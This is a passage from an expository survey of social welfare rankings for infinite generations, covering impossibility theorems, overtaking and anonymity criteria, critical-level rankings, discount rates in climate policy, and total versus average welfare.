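Economists usually want a function that gives each stream a number, so that they can look for the policy with the highest number. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed that no such function can satisfy finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if the only possible levels are 0 and 1. Their proof doesn't assume that the function is continuous. It shows that the function would need more non-overlapping gaps between its values than the real line can hold.

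Let the generations correspond one-to-one to the fractions between 0 and 1, listed in some order, say 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5, and so on. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let X(r) be the stream in which a generation has 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let Z(r) be the same stream with its first 0 raised to 1.

| Stream | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
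| X(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| Z(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| X(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |

Z(0.3) is better than X(0.3) by strong Pareto, so there must be a gap between the values the function assigns them. X(0.45) is better than Z(0.3). By finite anonymity, we can swap the first two entries of Z(0.3) without making it better or worse. X(0.45) has a 1 everywhere the rearranged stream does, and also has 1s where that stream doesn't, such as at 2/5.

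The same reasoning applies to any two numbers r and s with r below s. There are infinitely many fractions between them, so X(s) always has extra 1s, and the gap for r lies entirely below the gap for s. The function must therefore have a separate gap for every real number between 0 and 1. But each gap contains a fraction, and there are more real numbers than fractions, so this is impossible.

### Rankings that nobody can write down

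Policymakers could manage without a function if they had a rule for comparing any two streams. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that no such rule can be stated explicitly if it must satisfy finite anonymity and even only weak Pareto. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, and Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, proved that any complete ranking satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto depends on the axiom of choice or something like it. In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample to his first theorem, but his core results still stand.

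Lauwers shows that such a ranking would give us a non-Ramsey set, an object that nobody can construct. If we colour every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue, the colouring is non-Ramsey when each of these sets has both a red infinite subset and a blue one.

To get such a colouring from a ranking, we can treat each infinite set of whole numbers as the dates on which two streams alternate. The leading stream has 1s from the first date until just before the second, from the third until just before the fourth, and so on. The other stream has 1s in the remaining stretches after the first date. The set is red if the leading stream is better, and blue otherwise.

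| Dates | Leading stream | Other stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, … | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) |
| 2, 3, 6, 7, … | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) | (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) |

Suppose the set of all dates is blue, so (0, 1, 0, 1, …) is at least as good as (1, 0, 1, 0, …). If we drop date 1, the streams switch roles and the first 1 in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) becomes 0. This makes that stream worse, so the new leading stream, (0, 1, 0, 1, …), is strictly better and the smaller set is red.

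Suppose instead that the set of all dates is red, so (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is better. If we drop dates 1, 4 and 5, the new "other" stream is (1, 0, 1, 0, …) with its first and fourth entries swapped, and the new leading stream is (0, 1, 0, 1, …) with one 1 changed to 0. The other stream is now better, so the smaller set is blue. The same steps work for any infinite set of dates, though we may have to drop more dates.

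So anyone who could state a complete ranking with these properties could also state a non-Ramsey colouring, which requires the axiom of choice. As Lauwers concludes, a ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity is either incomplete or impossible to describe explicitly, so Svensson's ranking cannot be used to choose policies.

### Weaker Pareto principles

Another option is to weaken Pareto. Several authors have asked how many generations must gain, with none losing, before a function can assign a higher value to every such improvement and still satisfy finite anonymity. The table combines results from Dubey and colleagues with those in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026), and assumes at least two possible welfare levels.

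| Generations that must gain | When a function exists |
|---|---|
| At least one | Never |
| Infinitely many | Never |
| A share that keeps returning above some positive figure | Never |
| A share that eventually stays above some positive figure | Only with finitely many welfare levels |
| A share that approaches 100% | Only with finitely many welfare levels |
| All but finitely many | If no set of levels is ordered like the integers |
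| Everyone | If no set of levels is ordered like the integers |

The share is the fraction of generations up to a given date that gain. If blocks of generations that gain alternate with blocks that don't, and both kinds of block grow fast enough, the share can swing between almost 0% and almost 100% forever. Such a case meets the third requirement but not the fourth.

A set is ordered like the integers if its members form a chain with no lowest and no highest member. The whole numbers from 1 upwards contain no such set, because every group of them has a lowest member. The interval from 0 to 1 contains one, such as …, 1/4, 1/3, 2/3, 3/4, …. This chain was a problem for weak Pareto earlier because everyone could move up one place without changing the pattern.

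The new result in Dubey and Laguzzi's paper is the one about all but finitely many generations. When the levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the ranking behind their function places the stream with fewer generations at level 1 higher. If there's a tie, the stream with fewer at level 2 ranks higher, and so on, but the comparison stops at the first level with infinitely many generations.

This ranking even satisfies full anonymity, since it uses only the pattern. But some of its judgments are strange. It ranks one generation at 1 followed by infinitely many at a million below every generation at 2. It also ranks (1, 2, 1, 2, …) as equal to (1, 1, 1, 1, …), because the counting stops at level 1 in both.

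Dubey and Laguzzi's "almost weak Pareto" principle differs from Sakamoto's axiom, despite its name. It compares infinite streams in which everyone exists, and the finitely many exceptions must be no worse off. Sakamoto's axiom covers a finite group of possible people, and its one exception may be missing from an outcome altogether. The function therefore doesn't offer a way around Sakamoto's cycles.

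A function can also be proved to exist without an explicit rule for calculating it. In *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) replace anonymity with "strong equity". When two streams differ only for two generations, and the same generation is the worse off of the two in both streams, strong equity favours the stream that is better for that generation. They prove that a function satisfying strong equity exists exactly when the possible levels can be put in a list, but their general proof doesn't construct the function explicitly.

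They also give an explicit, complete ranking that satisfies strong equity and strong Pareto when every set of levels has a lowest member. Like the counting rule, it checks the lowest level first, but it looks at generations in order of date instead of counting them. It therefore places (2, 1, 2, 2, …) above (1, 2, 2, 2, …), which violates finite anonymity by treating generations differently because of when they live.

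### Overtaking

If we keep strong Pareto and finite anonymity, we have to accept an incomplete ranking. The best-known one is the overtaking criterion, from work by Atsumi and von Weizsäcker in 1965. One stream is better than another if its running total of welfare is higher from some date on, and they are equally good if their totals are the same from some date on.

Suppose the first generation could give up 3 units so that every later generation gains 1.

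| Total up to generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sacrifice: (5, 5, 5, 5, …) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Sacrifice: (2, 6, 6, 6, …) | 2 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 |

The sacrifice is better because its total is higher from the fifth generation on. This comparison doesn't require either total to be finite, and it gives every generation equal weight.

But overtaking can't rank some pairs of streams. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) differ by 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so neither overtakes the other. A variant called catching up requires only that a stream's total be at least as high from some date on, and it ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, …) higher. Even catching up can't compare (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …) with (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …), because the lead alternates each period. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite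 Utility Streams*, prove that no function preserves von Weizsäcker's overtaking criterion.

A more serious objection is that the result depends on the order in which we count people. Suppose we reorder the people in (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) in the same way for both streams, without changing anyone's welfare. One order gives (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …) and (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, …), so the first stream's running total exceeds the second's by an amount that grows without limit. Another order gives the second stream the growing lead. When each entry is a generation, we can order the entries by time. But that doesn't settle whom to count first among people born at the same time, and Frank Ramsey originally argued for impartiality on the ground that a generation's place in time shouldn't matter.

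### Reordering both streams together

Goodman and Lederman therefore use a principle called permutation invariance. If we rearrange two streams in the same way, their ranking relative to each other must not change. This is weaker than full anonymity, which lets us rearrange one stream and leave the other alone without changing the ranking. Strong Pareto satisfies permutation invariance, since a person who gains still gains wherever we list them, but the overtaking and catching-up criteria violate it.

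The two principles are consistent with each other, but they rule out completeness. The argument, which Goodman and Lederman credit to Amanda Askell, uses three streams:

- A = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)
- B = (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …)
- C = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, …)

Swapping the first person with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on turns A into B and B into A. So if A were better than B, B would also have to be better than A, and vice versa. A and B are therefore either equally good or incomparable. Suppose they are equally good. A is better than C by strong Pareto, so B is better than C. But if we leave the first person in place and swap the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, B and C change places, so C would also have to be better than B. This is a contradiction, so A and B are incomparable.

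Goodman and Lederman work out which streams we can still compare when only finitely many different welfare levels occur. Their method looks at each person's gain or loss in going from one stream to the other. If only finitely many people lose, the change is an improvement when the total gain, which may be infinite, exceeds the total loss. If only finitely many people gain, the change is for the worse when the total loss exceeds the total gain. If infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose, the streams are incomparable. The sacrifice in the table is still an improvement, because the losses total 3 and the gains are infinite, in whatever order we count them.

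They prove that this is the most complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto, permutation invariance and one further condition, meaning that it compares every pair of streams that any other such ranking compares. The further condition is that if one stream is at least as good as another, it remains so when we move both the same fraction of the way towards any third stream. This condition isn't needed when there are only two welfare levels, but it is with three, because a ranking without it could also place (2, 0, 2, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …). The result fails with infinitely many levels, where some rankings that satisfy all three conditions compare more pairs. In those rankings, a gain of 1 for infinitely many people can outweigh losses of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, although the gains and the losses both add up to infinity.

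The drawback is that the ranking ignores proportions. Suppose each generation has a hundred people. In one future, ninety-nine people in each generation are at 1 and the last is at 0. In the other, these levels are swapped. Infinitely many people are better off in each future than in the other, so Goodman and Lederman's ranking can't compare them. Overtaking ranks the first future higher, as almost anyone would.

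This becomes a bigger problem once policies change who exists. Suppose we extend the ranking to all possible people by counting non-existence as 10. Under Conservation, infinitely many later people live at 90, and under Depletion, infinitely many different people live at 50. Moving from Depletion to Conservation gains 80 for each person who exists only under Conservation and loses 40 for each person who exists only under Depletion. Both groups are infinite, so the policies are incomparable. The same problem arose for P-dominance with finite populations. Dropping the further condition might help here, because the comparison has the same form as (2, 0, 2, 0, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, …).

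### Numbers in place of people

One could instead match people by birth order rather than by identity. Many models assume that infinitely many people will live whatever we do, and number them in order of birth. We can then compare the millionth person under one policy with the millionth under another. But they are almost certainly different people, so this isn't really a Pareto comparison. If the policies lead to generations of different sizes, the two may not even belong to the same generation.

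The 2020 paper by Asheim and colleagues argues that this favours full anonymity. Suppose we can observe the list of welfare levels in a future but not who has them:

- Two futures with the same list look identical to us. A ranking of lists must treat every list as being as good as itself, so the two futures have to be equally good, whoever lives in them.
- Listing the same people in a different order doesn't change how good their future is.
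- So every list is as good as any rearrangement of it.

The first step extends Parfit's No-Difference View to infinite populations, which the paper acknowledges is a substantive moral claim. The argument also assumes that the numbers carry no information, but birth dates carry some, and we can observe them even when we can't say who will be born.

Full anonymity makes the two futures with a hundred people in each generation equally good, since both contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s. Van Liedekerke and Lauwers gave this example as a reason to reject full anonymity, and in *Strong anonymity and infinite streams*, Lauwers (2011) questions whether it suits a sequence of generations. Asheim and colleagues reply that such objections are weaker when there is no natural way to pair people across the two futures. I doubt that this reply helps much with the example, because a future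 in which ninety-nine people in every hundred do well seems better than one in which only one in every hundred does, even if nobody exists in both futures.

### Adding people to an infinite population

Asheim and colleagues then ask how much of Pareto we can keep alongside full anonymity. They assume a transitive ranking, which need not be complete, and four further conditions:

- Raising some people's welfare and lowering nobody's never makes things worse.
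- The ranking is continuous in the same sense as in Diamond's theorem.
- Taking a small enough amount from a better-off person to give one unit to a worse-off person never makes things worse.
- If adding one person at some level is acceptable, so is adding infinitely many people at that level.

The answer depends on the lowest welfare level that infinitely many people have or come arbitrarily close to. This is the limit inferior, called the "floor" here. The floor of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is 0, and so is the floor of (−5, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), because only one person is at −5. Raising one person's welfare can make a future better only if that person starts below the floor. It also follows that adding people to an infinite population never makes it better, however good their lives are.

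We can see why by adding someone at 100 to (1, 0, 1, 0, …). Adding someone at 1 would make no difference, because the result is a rearrangement of the original. Now suppose the third condition allows us to take 0.01 from the person at 100 to raise someone from 0 to 1. There are still infinitely many 0s and 1s, so apart from rearrangement, the only change is that the person at 100 is now at 99.99. We can repeat this 9,900 times, until that person is at 1, without making things worse. So adding someone at 100 is no better than adding someone at 1, which makes no difference.

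Asheim and colleagues compare this to Hilbert's Grand Hotel, which is full but can always fit another guest if everyone moves up one room. Their hotel also has room for new guests, but adding them never makes it better.

The fourth condition extends the result to infinitely many additions and gains, so (1, 0, 1, 0, …) is only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0, …). The same is true of (1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …), even though everyone is better off in it than in (0, 0, 0, 0, …).

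Asheim and colleagues (2022) define a utilitarian ranking for infinite populations on which adding people below the floor can make things worse. To compare two futures, it lists the people in each from the worst-off upwards, counts anyone above the floor as if they were at it, and adds up the differences between the two lists. If everyone else is at 50, adding one person at 40 makes the future worse by 10, although a life at 40 may be very good. Adding infinitely many people at 40 lowers the floor itself, and so is worse than adding one person at −5, which is an extreme form of the sadistic conclusion.

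The ranking looks more reasonable if welfare never falls over time. If welfare rises towards a limit without reaching it, every generation is below the floor, so a gain to any of them counts. Gains don't count only when low levels keep recurring forever, or when the people who gain are already at or above the floor. The 2020 paper infers that climate policy should help the worst-off future people and avoid creating lives with low wellbeing. It acknowledges that the result about adding people might be a "bitter pill", and that opponents can take it as more evidence that full anonymity is too strong.

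### Critical levels for generations without end

Kohei Kamaga avoids these results by keeping generations in order. In his framework, each generation is a finite list of welfare levels, whose length can vary from one policy to another. It doesn't matter who has which level within a generation, or whether we swap whole generations, as long as we swap only finitely many at a time.

Kamaga (2017), in *Infinite-horizon critical-level leximin principles*, describes three rankings from his earlier work that extend critical-level utilitarianism to infinitely many generations. The most restrictive compares Σ(u − c) for everyone born up to some date. After that date, each generation must be the same size under both policies, and the higher-ranked policy must be at least as good for every generation when we match people one for one. This ranking can't compare policies that change the size of every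 generation forever. The overtaking and catching-up versions can, because they compare running totals.

For example, let the critical level be 2. Under a policy of small generations, each generation has three people at 5 and adds 9 to the total. Under a policy of growth, the first generation has three people at 4, and each later generation has ten people at 3.

| Total above the critical level, up to generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
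|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generations | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 45 |
| Growth | 6 | 16 | 26 | 36 | 46 |

Growth moves ahead in the fifth generation and stays there. With a critical level of 3, later generations under growth would add no value, and keeping generations small would be better.

Kamaga's 2017 paper replaces the sum with absolute priority for the worst-off. To compare two populations of different sizes, we add imaginary people at the critical level to the smaller one until the sizes match. We then compare the worst-off person in each, then the next worst-off if they tie, and so on. In the example with a critical level of 2, growth is better from the second generation on, because its worst-off people are at 3 and the imaginary people are at 2.

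With a positive critical level, the overtaking and catching-up versions of this ranking avoid an infinite form of the repugnant conclusion. Unlike critical-level utilitarianism, which sometimes does so, they also never place a population of terrible lives above one of good lives below the critical level. But they still violate the mere-addition principle and imply the weak repugnant conclusion. The example shows how easily this happens, since replacing 3 with 2.01 for everyone in the later generations wouldn't change the ranking.

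In all of Kamaga's rankings, adding one person above the critical level makes an infinite future better. By Asheim and colleagues' theorem, no ranking can have this property while satisfying full anonymity and the theorem's other conditions. The overtaking and catching-up versions do it by relying on dates, so Goodman and Lederman's objection about the order of counting applies to them. They are also incomplete, and Kamaga notes that the results of Zame and Lauwers carry over to his framework, so nobody can write down a complete ranking that extends them.

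## Discounting and policy evaluation

Analysts who evaluate long-term policies rarely run into the problems of infinite populations, because they discount the future. If each year counts for sufficiently less than the year before, even an endless stream of value has a finite total, and analysts can compare any two policies. But the result depends heavily on the discount rate. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden 2023) contrasts two rates from the debate about climate change. William Nordhaus proposes 6% a year, based on the long-run return on capital, and Nicholas Stern suggests 1.5%, based on fairness between generations. Preventing $1 million of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $226,000 today at 1.5%, but just under $3,000 at 6%.

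### Ramsey and Koopmans

In a 1928 paper, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination, though he used a constant discount rate later in the paper. Chichilnisky and colleagues place him in a line of English writers that begins with Henry Sidgwick, who thought that when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness.

Pareto principles don't settle this dispute. With a fixed population, a discounted sum of welfare violates anonymity, but it satisfies strong Pareto because every person's welfare still has positive weight.

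The main case for discounting comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans, whose work Kenneth Arrow turned into two arguments. The first is that a continuous ranking of infinite streams that responds to every gain must favour earlier generations, which is close to Diamond's impossibility theorem. The second is that treating generations equally requires too much saving. Suppose the first generation has 100 units, and each unit it invests gives every later generation 0.01 units forever. Without discounting, each unit invested produces an infinite total gain, so investing 99 units is better than investing 98, and 99.9 is better still. If we discount by 2% per generation, the gains from each unit add up to only 0.5 units, so the first generation may keep that unit.

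In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a conference volume, Koopmans describes his method as "logical experiments". He applies different criteria to a simple model of technology and population growth to see which policies each one implies. On this approach, a principle that looks fair can still fail because of the policies it leads to.

Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that Koopmans meant his first argument to apply to other people's welfare, since his 1960 paper was about the impatience of a single consumer. They propose weighting each generation by its probability of existing, which avoids the infinite totals but doesn't fully answer the second argument. With an extinction risk of 0.1% per generation, each unit in the example still produces an expected gain of about 10 units, so the first generation would have to make large sacrifices.

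### Discounting welfare and discounting consumption

Most economists who discount consumption use the formula

r = ρ + θg

where r is the discount rate for consumption, ρ is the discount rate for welfare itself, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The parameter θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

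Ramsey objected only to ρ. The table shows the value of benefits 35 years from now, relative to the same benefits today, when θ is 1.

| ρ | Growth in consumption | r | An extra dollar | An equally good life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 2% | 2% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0% | −1% | −1% | 1.42 | 1 |

The first two rows give the same rate for different reasons. In the first, future people count for less because they live later. In the second, they count equally, but an extra dollar does less for them because they are richer. In the third, they are poorer than people today, so an extra dollar does more for them. Chichilnisky and colleagues point out that climate change could make this happen. The right rate therefore depends partly on which policy we choose, and analysts can't simply take it from financial markets.

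Rejecting ρ also doesn't guarantee a low discount rate. In the climate model of *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment*, raising the aversion to inequality between generations from 1.45 to 2 increases the interest rate from 4.4% to 5.5%. This lowers the carbon price from about $44 to $28 per tonne of carbon and raises peak warming to 3.2°C. Greater concern for equality leads to weaker climate policy because the model assumes future people will be richer.

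Analysts can also violate anonymity without discounting if they add up each generation's average welfare, as Kuruc and colleagues note. Raising one person's welfare by 10 adds 5 to the average of a generation of two, but only 1 to the average of a generation of ten. David de la Croix and Matthias Doepke propose keeping both discounting and a kind of anonymity by imagining souls that live many lives in succession. The souls count equally, but each prefers its good lives to come early. This doesn't solve the problem, because the people who live later still count for less.

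### Unanimity across generations

One might try to derive the discount rate from people's own preferences. In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, Feng and Ke (2018) assume that each person lives for one period and cares about consumption in later periods too, but less than about consumption in their own. A person's discount factor is the weight they give to the next period relative to the present one. The planner must use a constant discount factor so that she never revises a plan merely because time has passed.

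If the planner considers only people alive now, these assumptions lead to dictatorship. Suppose two people have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and the planner averages their preferences. She then gives the next period a weight of 0.7 and the one after that (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53, but a constant discount factor of 0.7 would give the later period 0.49. When people's discount factors differ, the planner can keep hers constant only by adopting one person's preferences and ignoring everyone else's.

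Feng and Ke therefore use a weaker principle, intergenerational Pareto. If everyone in the present and all later generations prefers one policy to another, the planner must prefer it too. To see how this limits the discount rate, suppose there is one person per generation, with a discount factor of 0.9. A project would lower utility by 0.87 units in the first period and raise it by 1 unit in the second.

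- The first person gains 0.9 − 0.87 = 0.03, so they favour the project.
- The second person gains 1 and bears no cost, so they favour it too.
- A planner with a discount factor of 0.85 rejects it, because 0.85 is less than 0.87.

This planner violates intergenerational Pareto because she is less patient than the people she serves. A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 never violates it. She may impose projects that the first person opposes, but this doesn't violate the principle because people don't all agree in those cases.

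With several people per generation, the result depends on whether they value the same things. If they do, the least patient person's opposition is enough to prevent unanimity, so the planner only has to be more patient than that person. But suppose one person cares about forests and another doesn't. For the first person, a project that affects only forests can have the same costs and benefits as the project in the example, while the second person is indifferent. If we add a tiny benefit for the second person, everyone favours the project, however impatient the second person is. A planner who is less patient than the first person may still reject it.

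The main theorem generalises this reasoning. It assumes that people's utility functions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others, and that people are at least as patient about distant periods as about near ones. Any social discount factor above the most patient person's long-run discount factor satisfies intergenerational Pareto and gives everyone some weight. Any factor below that threshold violates the principle if the time horizon is long enough. With an infinite horizon, the social factor must also be below 1.

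If the most patient person discounts by 0.1% per period, the planner can't discount by more than 0.1%. Feng and Ke take this to support the near-zero rate in Stern's review of climate policy. However, the theorem limits only ρ, so economic growth can still justify a much higher discount rate for consumption. One unusually patient person can set the limit, even among billions who are much less patient. Slight differences in taste are enough to move the limit from the least patient person's rate to the most patient person's.

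Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, studies a model with continuing population growth. In this model, people's concern for their descendants has almost no effect on how society ranks policies, provided that society already gives future generations enough weight.

The theorem also assumes that every generation contains the same N people under every policy, and that each person has exactly one successor, who inherits their tastes and patience. Without this assumption, it is unclear whose agreement the principle requires. If it requires agreement only from people who exist under both policies, the non-identity effect soon leaves only those alive now or about to be born, and the principle comes close to the version that leads to dictatorship. If we instead treat successors as the same people whatever the policy, we identify people by their place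 in a family line, as in the models of Golosov and colleagues. Feng and Ke's result therefore concerns how to weigh the interests of a given series of people, and doesn't determine whether a larger series would be better.

### Comparing people who are never alive together

Cost-benefit analysis usually doesn't require unanimity. It uses the Kaldor–Hicks test, which counts a policy as an efficiency gain if the people who benefit could compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they do. To apply the test, we have to measure everyone's gains and losses in a common unit, such as dollars this year.

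Barcons, Dávila and Schaab (2026), in *Intergenerational Welfare Assessments*, show that this is a problem in economies they call demographically disconnected, meaning that at no date is everyone alive. We can't express the gains of someone born in 2100 in units of consumption in 2030, because consumption in 2030 is worth nothing to them. The only units that always work are based on perpetual consumption, or consumption at every date. Everyone can use some part of such a unit, because everyone is alive at some date.

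With this unit, a change from a Pareto-efficient allocation can count as an efficiency gain. In a simple example, one person lives only at date 1 and another only at date 2. Each has 10 units of goods, and anything saved at date 1 doubles by date 2.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing saved | 10 | 10 |
| One unit saved | 9 | 12 |
| Change in units of perpetual consumption | −1 | +2 |

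A unit of perpetual consumption provides one unit of goods at each date. The first person can use only the unit provided at date 1, so losing one unit of goods is as bad for them as losing one unit of perpetual consumption. Similarly, the second person's gain is worth two units of perpetual consumption. The net change is +1 unit, so saving is an efficiency gain.

But the original allocation is Pareto efficient, because no change can give the second person more without taking something from the first. The first person is dead by date 2, so the second can't compensate them, and the two couldn't share the "gain" even in principle. The gain arises because the unit counts goods at both dates equally. If we valued goods at date 2 half as much as goods at date 1, in line with the return on saving, the gain and the loss would cancel out. So choosing a unit here has the same effect as choosing a discount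 rate.

Barcons and colleagues apply their method to standard models of overlapping generations, where it provides a new argument for social security and a new account of when an economy has too much or too little capital. They also separate gains that arise because financial markets work badly from gains that arise because people live at different times. A better financial market could capture only the first kind. The method can measure what an extra unit of consumption is worth to someone, but it does not put a value on their existence.

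### What a low rate implies for the old

Eden (2023) shows that the discount rate also affects how we should treat people who are alive at the same time. Suppose the market interest rate is 6% and society discounts consumption at 1.5%.

- If a 20-year-old saves $1, they will have about $33 at the age of 80.
- At a discount rate of 1.5%, $1 for an 80-year-old today is as good as about $2.44 for an 80-year-old in sixty years.
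- Today's 20-year-old will be 80 by then, and needs only 7.4 cents now to have $2.44.
- If society respects how people divide consumption over their own lives, 7.4 cents for the 20-year-old is as good as $1 for the 80-year-old today.

In other words, giving a 20-year-old $7.40 is as good as giving an 80-year-old $100. Eden's figure is $6, apparently because the calculation subtracts the interest rates instead of dividing by them. The general formula is 1 + rˢ = RM, where rˢ is the social discount rate, R is the return that makes a person willing to wait, and M is the amount for a young person that is as good as one unit for an old person. If people cannot borrow as much as they want, R exceeds the market return and M is even lower.

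We might want society to treat the old and the young equally (M = 1), to treat people equally regardless of when they are born (rˢ = 0 in an economy without growth), and to respect people's choices about their own lives. These three aims are inconsistent if people want compensation for waiting, because R is then greater than 1.

If people discount their own future by 4% a year and θ is 1, a planner who gives all generations equal weight should let 80-year-olds consume only a tenth as much as 20-year-olds. This policy makes everyone's lifetime better by their own standards, except for people who are already old when it starts. In Eden's climate model, a planner who discounts later generations by 0.1% instead of 4% makes average consumption 56 times higher after 2,000 years, but consumption is higher at every age only after about 800 years.

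One response is to keep the social rate close to the market rate. In an earlier version of the paper, Eden (2021) found in US spending data that consumption hardly varies with age after adjusting for household type. If people of different ages get the same benefit from an extra dollar, a planner who maximises the sum of welfare in each year has little reason to redistribute from old to young. The social discount rate would then lie between 0.2 percentage points below the market rate and 0.6 above it. But this also means discounting future generations' lifetime welfare, which Ramsey rejected.

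The argument is less clear when people differ in more than age. Buhai (2026), in *When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?*, gives an example in which an extra dollar is worth 6 to society if it goes to an old person, 8 if it goes to one young person, and 4 if it goes to another. Whether society favours the young therefore depends on which young person we compare with the old one. In a model calibrated to realistic earnings and savings, every direct comparison favours the young, but the overall ranking can favour the old, depending on how we combine separate groups of comparisons.

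The non-identity effect weakens Eden's reasoning less than Feng and Ke's, because Eden applies Pareto only within a single life and otherwise compares people who are alive at the same time. But Eden also assumes that every generation is the same size, so the formula doesn't cover discounting for policies that change how many people are born.

### When total and average welfare agree

For such policies, we need one of the formulas for ranking populations. Total and average welfare rank many invented examples differently, but Kuruc and colleagues argue that they often favour the same real policies. Their main illustration is a world in which average welfare rises every year while the population shrinks. We can calculate both values with invented rates. Suppose average welfare starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year, and population is measured as a multiple of its first-year size.

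| Population decline per year | People over all time | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 98 | 1.96 |
| 1.5% | 67 | 194 | 2.91 |

Slower decline is better on both measures. It raises the total because more people have good lives, and it raises the average because a larger share of all the people who ever exist live later, when life is better.

The two best-known formulas, total and average welfare, rank the two futures the same way, but other reasonable formulas may rank them differently. Slowing the decline adds about 17 people with an average welfare of 5.8. With a critical level above 5.8, these additional lives make the outcome worse, and with a critical range from 0 to 10, the two futures are incomparable.

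The model also assumes that population has no effect on how fast welfare grows. Kuruc and colleagues think this is conservative, because economists have found evidence that larger populations speed up economic growth. Charles Jones has shown that, in theory, growth could stop if population keeps falling.

Kuruc and colleagues also review more detailed studies:

- In climate models, Scovronick and colleagues (2017) and Arrhenius and colleagues (2021) found that emissions should fall well below business as usual on either measure.
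- Lawson and Spears (2018) and Greaves (2019) studied the best population size when resources are limited, and found that the choice of measure made little difference to the conditions for it.
- Kuruc and McFadden (2021) found that if animals on factory farms have lives worse than never existing, having slightly fewer of them raises both total and average welfare across species.

This is good evidence that uncertainty about population ethics needn't prevent us from acting on climate change. But most of it concerns the direction in which policy should move. Two measures can both support lower emissions but imply different answers about how large the cuts should be, or how much we should pay for them.

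### When they disagree

The measures disagree when a policy adds people whose lives are good but worse than the average would otherwise be. Suppose, for example, that 10 billion people are alive now, and preventing extinction would lower their welfare from 50 to 48. If humanity survives, another 90 billion people will live later.

| | Average welfare | Total welfare (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50 | 500 |
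| Survival, later people at 50 | 49.8 | 4,980 |
| Survival, later people at 55 | 54.3 | 5,430 |

If later people live no better than people do today, average welfare is higher with extinction, although total welfare is almost ten times higher with survival. If later people have a welfare level of 55, both measures are higher with survival, so the agreement between them depends on continued progress.

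The ranking of two outcomes by average welfare can also depend on whether we count people the choice doesn't affect, such as the dead. If 100 billion people have already lived at an average welfare of 20, the overall average is 22.7 with extinction and 34.9 with survival, even if later people have a welfare of only 50.

*Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* describes a climate model in which policies change the probability of early extinction. This risk affects the choice of policy more than other damage from climate change. Giving more value to large populations usually favours stricter policy, and more aversion to inequality usually favours weaker policy, though sometimes it does the opposite. Kuruc and colleagues mention that Méjean and colleagues (2020) likewise found less agreement between measures when extinction was possible.

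Policies that aim to change the birth rate are another source of disagreement. *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?* presents evidence that lower fertility can raise income per person while reducing emissions. If this is right, a smaller population could be better off on average, while the total might rise or fall. Suppose lower fertility leads to 80 people at 11 instead of 100 people at 10. The average rises, but the total falls from 1,000 to 880. To raise the total, the 80 people would need to average more than 12.5.

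Kuruc and colleagues recommend testing policies with a general formula whose parameters determine how much population size, the critical level and inequality matter. A simple version that leaves out the last two is nᵃ × average welfare, where n is the number of people. It ranks populations by their average welfare when a is 0 and by their total welfare when a is 1. In the fertility example, the larger population ranks higher only when a is above about 0.43.
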